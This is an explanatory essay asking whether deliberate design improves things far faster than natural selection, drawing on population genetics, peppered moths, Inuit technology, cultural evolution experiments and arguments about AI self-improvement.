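# Does deliberate design improve things orders of magnitude faster than natural selection?

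## Natural selection, design and the claim about their speed

Natural selection and deliberate design both produce complicated things that work. Selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce eyes, wings and brains, while engineers produced cameras, aircraft and computers within a few centuries. In recent decades, this contrast has been used in an argument about artificial intelligence. If designers improve things faster than selection because they can think ahead, the argument goes, then AI systems that think better than people might improve things faster than human designers. Whether the contrast supports that conclusion depends on what selection and design each do, step by step.

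### Selection in a population of moths

Peppered moths rest by day on bark, where birds hunt them. In Britain around 1800, almost all were pale with dark speckles, which hid them well on lichen-covered trees. Coal smoke then killed much of the lichen and blackened the bark, and by 1895 about 98% of the peppered moths in Manchester were black.

The black form began with a mutation, an accidental change in the DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Van’t Hof, Campagne and colleagues, in *The industrial melanism mutation in British peppered moths is a transposable element*, traced it to one event, in which a mobile stretch of DNA about 22,000 letters long landed inside a gene called *cortex*. The most likely single date is 1819, but the uncertainty is large, with half of the probability falling before 1763. Historians usually cite a sighting in Manchester in 1848 as the first. A moth needs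 only one copy of the altered gene to be black, and it passes that copy to about half of its offspring, which allowed the colour to outlast the first black moth.

Natural selection is a change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many offspring their bearers leave. A variant's fitness is the average number of offspring its bearers leave, compared with the rest of the population. Birds caught fewer of the black moths on sooty trees, so black moths left more offspring and made up a larger share of the next generation, a year later.

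Some biologists came to doubt the birds' role, partly because earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks. To answer them, the British geneticist Michael Majerus ran a much larger experiment in a Cambridgeshire garden with clean air. Over six years, he released 4,864 live moths onto branches at natural densities and checked four hours after sunrise which ones had gone. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results after his death, in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). The daily survival rate of black moths was about 91% of that of pale ones, and Majerus saw birds eat roughly a quarter of the moths that disappeared. With the soot gone, selection now favoured pale moths. In the old industrial heartland, the black form fell from about 99% of moths in 1970 to under 5%.

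The selection coefficient, written *s*, measures the strength of selection as a variant's proportional reproductive advantage, so *s* = 0.03 means 3% more offspring on average. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* (Thompson, 2026) cites an extreme case, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's estimate of 0.332 for the rise of the black moths. Haldane measured the disadvantage of the pale moths, and if they leave a third fewer offspring than black moths, then black moths leave about 50% more than pale ones. Selection on the meadow spittlebug, which Thompson studied, is more ordinary. Its dark forms in Minnesota have had a disadvantage of one to two percent per generation, probably because the climate has warmed. The dark share of females fell from 22% to 14% between 1974 and 2021. That took 47 generations, the same number it took black moths to go from the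 first report in Manchester to predominating there.

Small advantages matter because they compound. In a simplified population without sex, a variant with *s* = 0.5 spreads from one individual in a thousand to 999 in a thousand in about 34 generations. With *s* = 0.03, this takes about 470. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. The black variant came close to fixation in some places but never reached it. Pale copies of the gene survived, many of them in black moths that carried one copy of each version, so the pale form could return without a new mutation when the air cleared. Most new variants get nowhere near fixation. Even a helpful mutation starts in a single animal, which a bird may eat before it reproduces. Population geneticists have formulas for the odds of fixation and for the waiting time.

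The mutation arose independently of the soot. Biologists call such variation blind because variants arise without information about which of them will succeed, though some may arise more often than others. *Engineering is evolution* (Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, 2024) cites a classic experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, which suggested that populations adapt through random mutations that some members already carry, and that selective pressure does not cause the helpful mutations.

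### Design as search with a model

A builder who wants a floor that does not bounce might have planks 5 centimetres thick and 20 centimetres wide to use as joists, the timbers under the floorboards. The builder could lay them flat, nail down the boards, walk about, and try something else if the floor sags. A builder who knows some mechanics can skip most of this by calculating the stiffness of the planks before cutting anything. The stiffness of a rectangular beam is proportional to its width and to the cube of its depth. A plank turned on its edge is a quarter as wide and four times as deep, so it is ¼ × 64 = 16 times as stiff and bends about one-sixteenth as much.

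The formula here is a model, which the designer can use instead of building and testing a floor. Deliberate design means using a model of how an artifact will behave to choose what to try when making or changing it. The model may be an equation, a computer simulation or a picture in a carpenter's head. It is never complete (a plank may have a hidden knot), so a careful builder still tests the finished floor by jumping on it. Evaluation means finding out how good a candidate is, whether by use, experiment, simulation or proof. A good model lets the designer do most of it without building the candidate.

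Castle and colleagues, who work on engineering living cells, describe design as a cycle. People modify or recombine ideas, build, simulate or imagine them, assess the results and carry the best ones into another round. The number of candidates they can examine is the number per round times the number of rounds, which for most problems is a tiny fraction of the possible designs. For example, a promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell reads a gene. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible promoters of 100 letters, far too many for anyone to find the best one by random trial. The search becomes manageable if an engineer starts from a promoter that already works and varies only the region that affects its strength. But about a tenth of random sequences of that length show some promoter activity, so an engineer who needs only a passable promoter can do without much knowledge. Knowledge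 generally saves more work where good designs are rarer.

Foresight means choosing a change now because of its predicted effects, including effects that depend on later changes. Suppose a builder plans to add a staircase to the house next month and leaves a hole in the floor for it. Until then the hole makes the floor worse, and someone might fall through it, but the builder accepts this because of the stairs. A builder who used plain trial and error, keeping whatever works best today, would board up the hole. Natural selection cannot favor a change for the sake of a later benefit. A moth population may happen to contain a few black individuals, but selection cannot make them more common in preparation for future factories.

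### The fitness landscape

The fitness landscape, which the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, helps in comparing natural selection with deliberate design. It maps each possible design to how well it does, with similar designs close together and better designs higher up. Offspring resemble their parents, so a population explores designs similar to its current ones, and selection tends to move it uphill.

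A population that climbs this way can end up on a low hill, separated from a higher one by a fitness valley, a stretch of worse designs between two good ones. The floor with the hole is in such a valley, between the solid floor and the floor with a staircase. A designer with foresight can deliberately accept a worse design to reach a better one. Selection alone works against every step down, although a population can sometimes cross by chance.

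The picture is slightly misleading because a drawn landscape has only two horizontal directions, while organisms can differ in thousands of ways, so what looks like a valley on paper may have a path around it. The landscape also changes over time. Within two centuries, soot raised the black moths' part of it and clean air lowered it again.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The weak claim is that deliberate design usually improves things faster than natural selection does. The strong claim is that design is faster by orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten), that foresight is the reason, and that AI will widen the gap. A person can accept the estimate of the gap's size while rejecting the explanation and the forecast.

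The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the strong form early and bluntly in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). He writes that selection needs several million years to produce a new complex adaptation, while a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He also repeats a dinner-table remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. Taken literally, that is a gap of about thirteen orders of magnitude. He grants that biology is still ahead in places, since nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the forecast about AI in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect the human lead over nature to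 hold "with even more force" once AIs design better than people and do the same mental work hundreds of thousands of times faster.

The claim about speed often comes with another claim. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a short wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor on the discussion site LessWrong, holds both that evolution searches slowly and that it can reach only a small part of the space of possible designs. A process might improve what it has quickly and still be unable to arrive at a wheel, and then no ratio of speeds would describe the difference between that process and design.

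The claim matters to AI because of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough. Quotations often leave out that condition, though Gizmodo has reprinted it.

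An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea than fast economic growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an economy could double every few months by running many copies of human-level minds, without anyone being smarter than people are now. Good's argument depends on greater intelligence repeatedly producing better designers. Researchers now use the broader term recursive self-improvement for a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. How large the returns on each round would be is a separate question.

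Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish. The change from natural selection to human design is the closest historical precedent for one kind of designer overtaking another, so people on both sides of the debate return to it. AI Impacts' research project *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* similarly looks for patterns that might apply to intelligence by studying problems that both evolution and engineers have solved, such as efficient flight.

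### Four positions and where they part

Four accounts compete to explain the speed of human technology, or to say how remarkable it is:

- On the foresight account, people improve things quickly because they can model the results of a change before making it and can plan several changes together.
- On the cultural account, the speed comes from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone.
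- On the blind-trial account, inventors also proceed by variation and selection, and their foresight is mostly the residue of earlier trials.
- On the evolvability account, populations can become better at producing useful heritable variation, so a fixed picture of slow, random mutation underrates evolution.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Manchester's moth population took 47 years to turn black, which was also 47 generations and involved the deaths of an unknown number of pale moths. The builder chose the joists in a minute, but the process took several centuries if we include the time other people spent working out the mechanics of beams. Defenders of foresight will tend to count the minute, while defenders of culture will tend to count the centuries.

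Other differences are matters of fact. Population genetics puts limits on how fast selection can go, and biologists have measured how fast organisms change, though the fast cases, like the moth, may be poor guides to how long a new organ takes to evolve. Problems that engineers and evolution have both solved allow a closer comparison. De Lorenzo (2018), in *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, argues that a functional problem tends to have certain favoured solutions, which random exploration and rational design can both reach, even though the biologist François Jacob's description of evolution as tinkering makes it sound quite unlike engineering. Designs that gradual evolution rarely reaches bear more directly on foresight, because they may lie across the valleys that a planner can cross on purpose.

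The accounts also differ in how much testing the design required. With the beam formula, a builder could design a floor without first building a trial one, but no formula yet lets a drug company skip trials in patients. When a designer has to wait for a test result, thinking faster shortens only the work before and after the wait.

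## The case that foresight makes design far faster

Natural selection can test a moth's new wing colour only through whether moths that have it survive and breed, while a builder can reject a bad floor design on paper. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge based an early forecast about AI on this contrast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", whereas people can try out "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster still to gain a similar speed advantage over people.

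Vinge did not explain where "thousands" came from, and his figure is nine or ten orders of magnitude smaller than the lead Kenyon's remark gives a graduate student. Yudkowsky's 2007 post has firmer numbers for the natural selection side of the comparison. It uses two formulas from population genetics, one for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread and one for the chance that it spreads at all.

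### How long one mutation takes to spread

For a mutation with selection coefficient *s* in a population of *N* individuals, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the average time as

generations to fixation = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mutation with *s* = 0.03 therefore needs 768 generations in a population of 100,000, and 875 in a population of 500,000.

The formula comes from compound growth. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers starts at about 1 to *N*, with a single mutant, and reaches about *N* to 1 when only one non-bearer remains, so it has to grow by a factor of *N*². Each generation multiplies the ratio by 1 + *s*, so when *s* is small this takes about ln(*N*²)/*s*, or 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, generations. Population size matters little because the formula uses its logarithm. Ten times as many animals add only about 150 generations to the 768, while an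 advantage one-tenth as large makes the process take ten times as long.

Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, uses the same expression for organisms that carry one copy of each gene. Most animals carry two, but Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, found that this makes surprisingly little difference to the total time, even though some mutations have their full effect only in animals with two copies of the mutation. He also found that the time can vary substantially from one mutation to the next, even in very large populations, so 768 is an average and a poor prediction for any single mutation. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, report that the link between *s* and fixation time gets more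 complicated when populations grow or shrink.

The 2007 post also calculates how long a 1% advantage takes to spread through a population of a million, its estimate for humans in hunter-gatherer times. The answer is 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years at 25 years a generation. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same figure for a 3% advantage, but the formula gives about 921 generations. This error makes selection look three times slower than it should, which hardly matters in an argument about orders of magnitude.

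### Why most helpful mutations disappear

The second formula is simpler:

probability of fixation = 2*s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, and the other 94% of such mutations die out.

The factor of 2 comes from a short calculation. In a population of steady size, each copy of the mutation leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation on average, but the number varies and is often zero. A copy's line survives with probability *p*, and it dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, then 1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*). For small *s*, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*.

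Haldane published this result in 1927. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. Good mutations therefore disappear more often in a species where a few lucky parents produce most of the young. To check the simple version, *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a population of 250,000 and introduced a single mutant 200,000 times at each strength of selection. The simple version held for small advantages but overestimated the chance for larger ones. For the black moths, whose advantage was around 50%, it would give a 100% chance, while the Poisson equation gives about 58%.

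These losses also delay evolution. The 2007 post assumes one copying error per hundred million DNA letters in each generation, so in a population of a million, a particular mutation turns up about once every hundred generations. Each time, it has a 6% chance of spreading, so the population waits almost 1,700 generations on average for a copy that will spread. That copy then takes about 921 generations to spread through the population. The wait would be much shorter if any of a thousand different mutations would work.

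### Parts that depend on other parts

A single mutation rarely makes a complicated organ, so Yudkowsky considers a mutation B that helps only animals that already have another mutation, A. Other genes are part of a gene's environment, and B is worth little unless A is common. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage alongside A and none without it. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance is 10%, a hundred times higher.

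So A has to spread first, then B. A revised version of A, which Yudkowsky calls A*, can then spread because it works better when B is present. A* may be useless without B, although the original A was useful alone. In this way selection can build machinery whose parts all depend on one another, even though each step had to be advantageous when it was taken.

Yudkowsky estimates that a new complex adaptation takes several million years, allowing a thousand generations for each step. At that rate, three steps would take only about 75,000 years in an animal that breeds as slowly as humans. An adaptation would need roughly a hundred steps in a row, or long waits for the right mutations, to take several million years. That may be reasonable for an eye, but the estimate depends on the number of steps, which the formulas do not provide.

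The steps can also overlap, though they still have to come in order. In the comments under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky conceded that B would come under significant selection once half of the population had A. A reaches that share in about half the time it takes to spread, since the ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows from 1 to *N* to even in the first half and from even to *N* to 1 in the second. If each mutation starts to spread when the previous one reaches 50%, a long series takes about half as long as it would with no overlap.

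Mutations that help only as a set spread less easily. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes five genes, each present in 10% of the population, that give a large advantage only when one animal has all five. By chance, one animal in 100,000 would have the full set. If that animal had a single copy of each gene, all on different chromosomes, only about one in 32 of its young would inherit all five.

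A species also has to find its own solutions. Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* treats each reproducing population as a separate "evolution", and foxes gain nothing when snakes evolve a better venom. Even within a species, a gene spreads only as fast as its bearers reproduce. Yudkowsky compares this to Henry Ford having to sell each car to pay for the parts of the next 1.01 cars, with no investors to speed things up and no rivals to copy the design. Bacteria do often pick up genes from other species, viruses occasionally carry genes between animals, and related species sometimes interbreed, but a fox has no practical way of acquiring a snake's venom glands.

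### Why organisms stay far from physical limits

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if natural selection were a good designer, billions of years of it should have pushed organisms close to what physics allows. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a world where redwoods stand at least half as tall as the tallest buildings and the toughest animals have skin at least half as hard as the hardest known materials. Real organisms fall far short of those levels, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the reason is that natural selection has trouble reaching large parts of the space of possible designs.

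Proponents give three reasons why natural selection is slower than design. Selection pressure is limited, and a single mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread. Every feature began as a copying error in an earlier design, so selection can't easily produce designs very different from existing ones. It also has trouble producing changes that are useful only when several happen together.

Selection pressure is limited partly because some of it goes to removing new harmful mutations. If copying errors give a harmful mutation to ten more individuals each generation, about ten carriers have to die or fail to breed each generation to keep it from becoming more common. Species that reproduce sexually need fewer of these deaths, because one death can remove several harmful mutations at once. Still, a feature that matters only slightly can decay while selection acts strongly on something else.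 Yudkowsky and Soares think this is how humans lost many of the smell genes that other primates still have.

The redwoods and the hard skin are weaker evidence than they look. A tree three times as tall might well leave fewer offspring. An animal has to grow its skin out of food, at body temperature, and repair it while using it, whereas a steelworks has a furnace and can be shut down for maintenance. According to the supplement, there may be some particular reason why iron hides are a bad idea, but that would not explain why no other feature comes close to the limits either. Better evidence would be a fault that puts an animal at a disadvantage and persists because the repair needs several changes at once. The supplement's example is a nerve that takes a long detour down the giraffe's neck.

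### What designers can do that selection cannot

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky says a programmer can design a hundred-part mechanism in an afternoon because people can design a part with later parts in mind, change several connected parts at once, learn from a single test, find the source of a problem, and decide which changes are worth trying.

Adding an undo button to a drawing program uses all of these. The programmer first makes the program keep a record of every change to the picture, which slows the program down and helps nobody until the button exists. The button may also require a new way of storing shapes, which means rewriting every tool that draws one. Any one of those edits alone would break the program, but the programmer makes them all before running it again. If the program then crashes, that single crash may be enough to find the mistake. The error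 message gives a line number, the programmer works out what went wrong there, and thousands of other lines can stay as they are. The programmer has probably also thought of two or three other ways to build the button and dropped them without writing any code.

The programmer can plan ahead and change parts together, so the intermediate versions don't all have to work. The programmer's other abilities reduce the number of trials. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution needs far more examples to learn from (in statistical terms, has a far higher sample complexity) than an engineer who studies individual cases. This may be partly because, by the 2*s* formula, 94% of mutations with a 3% advantage die out, so the fate of one mutant's descendants is almost no guide to whether the mutation was beneficial.

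Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a similar distinction in a paper on biological and mechanical systems. In his summary, quoted in Futurismic's *intelligent design*, he says that an evolving organism has to keep working after each uncoordinated change, while designers can make widespread changes that fit together. He adds that an intermediate design can be useful as a concept even if it would work badly as a physical object. The half-finished undo button is an example, since it only has to lead to the finished one.

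*Organic vs machine evolution*, a short reply to Drexler from the Foresight Institute, points out that evolution happens in the genome, so workable designs need to be close together genetically but can differ greatly as physical objects. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, for example, the muscles, blood vessels and skin generally grow to fit, without a separate mutation for each. One genetic change can therefore produce several coordinated changes in the body, which the list of designers' abilities might suggest only designers can do. The mutation still occurs without foresight, though.

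### Does foresight explain the gap?

The 768 generations are the time one mutation takes to spread, but many can spread at once, so a population can gain more than one mutation every 768 generations. A commenter called billr raised roughly this objection under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, pointing to the millions of organisms that are, in effect, experiments running at the same time.

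Desai and Fisher (2006), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculated that when helpful mutations are rare, the fitness of an asexual population rises by about *NUs*² per generation. Here *N* is the population size, *U* is the chance that an individual acquires a new helpful mutation, and *s* is the fitness advantage the mutation gives. The population produces *NU* such mutations per generation, a fraction proportional to *s* escape early extinction, and each survivor eventually adds *s* to everyone's fitness. The rate is limited by how rarely helpful mutations arise and does not depend on how long they take to spread.

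In larger populations, new helpful mutations appear before earlier ones have finished spreading. Without sex, those in different family lines compete, and at most one line can take over. The pace of adaptation then rises only with the logarithm of population size and mutation rate. Sex reduces the loss of helpful mutations, because offspring can inherit one from each parent.

Many helpful mutations can spread at the same time. Using estimates for an African population of fruit flies, Stephan calculates that during the roughly 20,000 generations one helpful mutation takes to spread, selection could begin to carry about 20 others to fixation on the same chromosome. Selection has also acted on many human variants at once. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for variants that selection has made more common over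 the past 10,000 years. They found 479 with a probability above 99%, according to *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*. These hundreds of variants were spreading within a period of only about 400 human generations, which is too short for a new mutation with a 1% advantage to go from one person to everyone.

The fixation formula is a poor measure of how fast a whole organism improves. It is more useful for improvements that depend on one another, because a mutation that is useless without a particular other mutation gains little from 400 unrelated ones spreading at the same time. The case for foresight is therefore much stronger for a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts than for a hundred separate improvements, such as thicker fur, better digestion and disease resistance.

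Even for interdependent parts, selection could be slow because organisms breed slowly as well as because it is blind. Genetic algorithms help separate these causes by keeping the search blind but speeding up the breeding. They make random changes to candidate designs on a computer, score the results and breed from the best, and they can run through thousands of generations in less time than a caterpillar takes to become a moth. Some of the post's first readers suggested that blind search might be worthwhile if each test required few enough resources. Yudkowsky replied in 2007 that genetic algorithms could match people at adjusting a single shape to meet dozens of criteria, or at writing very short programs, but did badly on anything larger because the number of possibilities exploded. Another commenter, Luke_A_Somers, recalled a fellow student who spent half a semester evolving a circuit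 that could pass seven bits from seven inputs to seven outputs in the right order.

An old comment and a student project are weak evidence, but they are relevant. If blind search gets stuck on large designs even when each trial takes a fraction of a second, slow breeding can't fully explain why natural selection is slower than design.

It would still be unclear how foresight works. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky considers how a programmer can design so much in an afternoon. He writes, "I don't know all the answer", and guesses that science does not know either. He offers a phrase about backward chaining (reasoning from a goal to the steps that would reach it), but admits that the phrase would not enable anyone to build a human. This matters for the forecast about AI, because it is hard to predict what more foresight would achieve without knowing how much of the programmer's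 speed comes from foresight.

Some of that speed clearly comes from things other than foresight. Yudkowsky points out that the programmer then posts the code to the Internet, where anyone can use it. This is a huge advantage over snakes and foxes, but it comes from copying, and people can copy code without understanding it. The programmer also used a language that other people had designed and libraries that others had written and debugged over many years.

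## The case that accumulated culture supplies the speed

Yudkowsky's programmer could add an undo button in an afternoon partly because other people had already built the language and the libraries. On the cultural account, that inheritance explains most of the speed. Its best-known defenders are the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson. They think even small groups of hunter-gatherers depend on tools nobody could invent alone. People developed these tools over many generations by copying one another, making small changes and preferring the versions that seemed to work.

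*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) responds to psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that humans could settle almost everywhere on land because they reason well about causes. Pinker describes people inventing tools and traps by running mental models of the world, then testing and adjusting them within a lifetime. This is close to the foresight account, applied to prehistory. The main evidence against it comes from the Arctic.

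### What a newcomer to the Arctic would have to work out

The Central Inuit lived around King William Island in northern Canada, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. They needed fitted clothes to hunt in that cold. They made the best parkas from caribou fur, because its hairs hold air and insulate better than seal or polar bear fur, and they used caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women twisted thread from the sinew along the animal's spine and sewed with bone needles so fine that they made holes narrower than the thread.

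In winter they camped on the sea ice in snow houses about 3 metres high, with entrance tunnels below floor level to reduce heat loss. Skins hung inside the walls kept the snow near freezing while the air inside reached 10 to 20 °C. No trees grow there, so they burned seal fat in soapstone lamps with moss wicks. They caught the seals at breathing holes in the ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it with snow and hung a bit of down over the gap. When the down moved, sometimes hours later, the hunter struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal and stayed attached to a line.

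These things depended on one another. The lamp needed seal fat, the seal hunt needed clothes warm enough to stand still in, the clothes needed caribou, and the caribou hunt needed a bow.

The bow alone was a hard problem. With yew, a bowyer can make a long bow that bends gently. The Inuit had driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows were short and had to bend more sharply. A thicker bow is more powerful, but its surface stretches more as it bends, and too much stretching breaks it. Inuit bowyers made the limbs thin and wide, and curved them away from the archer so that they stored more energy when strung. They also lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. Elsewhere people glued the sinew on, but the available glues would probably have failed in the damp cold.

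A clever newcomer might think of any one of these tricks. But length, width, taper, curve and lashing all affect one another, and a broken bow doesn't show which of them was wrong. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add in *The cultural evolution of technology* that bows and kayaks depend on physical principles that engineers have understood for only two or three centuries. They guess that an Inuit technology manual would run to hundreds of pages, and the newcomer would have to work it all out while finding enough to eat.

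### Explorers who starved and Inuit who lost their kayaks

Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd's Leakey Foundation post *Culture*. Inuit had lived in the area for at least 700 years, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the local Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

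Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test of human inventiveness. The crew was far larger than Central Inuit groups, lead from the tins may have poisoned the men, and they had little reason to practise hunting seals while the tinned food lasted. Amundsen's success is better evidence about speed, because he learned in two winters what the Inuit had taken many generations to develop.

A better test came from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and the three-pronged fishing spears called leisters. By custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so there were no tools left to copy. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at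 once, and the population grew. They had been unable to reinvent the tools themselves, even though they had lived in the Arctic all their lives, needed the tools and remembered that they existed.

### How copying can build a bow

Boyd and colleagues also have to explain how the tools arose if nobody could invent them. An apprentice starts by copying a bow that already works. Any improvement the apprentice makes then passes to whoever copies the apprentice, instead of being lost at death like a solitary inventor's.

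Easy copying alone does not make a population better off. In a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, some people spend effort finding out what works, and others skip that effort by copying someone at random. Copiers do better while they are rare, so copying spreads. But the environment changes now and then, and as copiers increasingly copy other copiers, more of what they learn is out of date. Eventually copiers do no better than learners, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied anyone. For culture to help, people have to build on what they copy or choose carefully when and whom to copy.

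Small improvements are the easiest to find. A tiny random change to a decent bow has roughly even odds of making it better, because it moves the design either towards the best one or away from it. A large random change usually makes the bow worse, since few large changes bring it closer to the best design. Bowyers can therefore improve their bows a lot by tinkering, even if they don't know why a change helped.

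People also prefer to copy those who succeed. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, and it is thicker, tapers less and has a different sinew plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait matters. As others do the same, the plait spreads because bows that have it shoot farther, and the other two features do no harm. Someone else might combine the best local bowyer's design with the plait that a good hunter uses in the next camp, and so make a better bow than any in the previous generation without having a new idea. Foxes cannot borrow traits from snakes in this way. A gene also spreads only when its bearers breed, while a good plait can spread through several camps within one lifetime.

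The West Greenland kayak keel illustrates how culture accumulates improvements. Inuit hunters there could not shoot from kayaks because the boats veered off course while the hunters aimed. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude boards below the waterline, where the boards worked. Small improvements over the next 50 years produced the modern keel. The decisive step, putting the board below the waterline, was an accident, though Reimer had a goal and knew where to look for ideas.

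Cultural improvement is slow compared with software development. North American blacksmiths took about a century to give the European axe a heavier, flat-backed head, and European shipbuilders took more than 500 years to develop the modern rudder. Boyd and colleagues cite Charles Perreault's estimate that culture changes artifacts about fifty times faster than evolution changes bodies, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

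### Population size and the Tasmanian dispute

The process also needs enough people. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, so skill declines unless an occasional pupil does better and others notice. If one pupil in 200 surpasses the master, a group that trains 1,000 pupils in a generation can expect five who do, while a group that trains 50 will have none in about three generations out of four. Small groups also lose skills by bad luck, for example when the best bow maker dies suddenly or is too unsociable to attract apprentices.

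Henrich used this model to explain Tasmania, where the toolkit gradually became simpler after the sea cut the island off from mainland Australia. On his account, there were too few Tasmanians to keep up the harder skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006, questioning in the title of his reply whether the tools reflected "maladaptive imitation or adequate technology". If the Tasmanians stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them, the simpler toolkit doesn't show that they had lost the skills. The Polar Inuit are a clearer case of loss, since they readopted their tools as soon as they could.

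Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the models' results depend on how the modeller defines a complex technology. Population size mattered much less when they used a definition from the social scientist Herbert Simon, and they concluded that the available evidence could not show which definition was right. In the field, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones, but an earlier study by Mark Collard and colleagues, mostly of northern peoples in the Americas, found no such link. Boyd and colleagues reply that those peoples probably exchanged ideas with their neighbours, which makes the size of the relevant population hard to estimate. Laboratory results are more favourable. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and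 alternative designs*, a review of experiments, reports more accumulation in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

### The wheel experiment

If designs improve mainly through tinkering and copying, they should be able to improve while their makers' understanding stays the same. Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2019. They gave students in Lille, France, a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things affect the speed. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, while moving the top and right-hand weights outwards gives it a better start.

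The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and all but the first in a chain saw their predecessor's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, cutting the wheel's time to cover the track from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, while guessing would average 3.3.

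In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Speeds rose about as much as before, and understanding again barely changed. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

The students improved the wheel without understanding it better, but intuition guided their choices. A chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible settings, and students tended to put extra weight at the top and right, where it helps. Derex and colleagues acknowledged that these intuitions had sped up the search.

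François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, objected to the understanding test. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he recalls noticing that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, but it was never correct. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have picked it a third of the time. His team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, reported that understanding rose along with speed. They argue that people use technical reasoning, a practical grasp of how physical things behave, to make sense of what they copy. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a further experiment,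 in which participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The chains still improved, and their solutions grew more alike, which is hard to explain by faithful copying alone.

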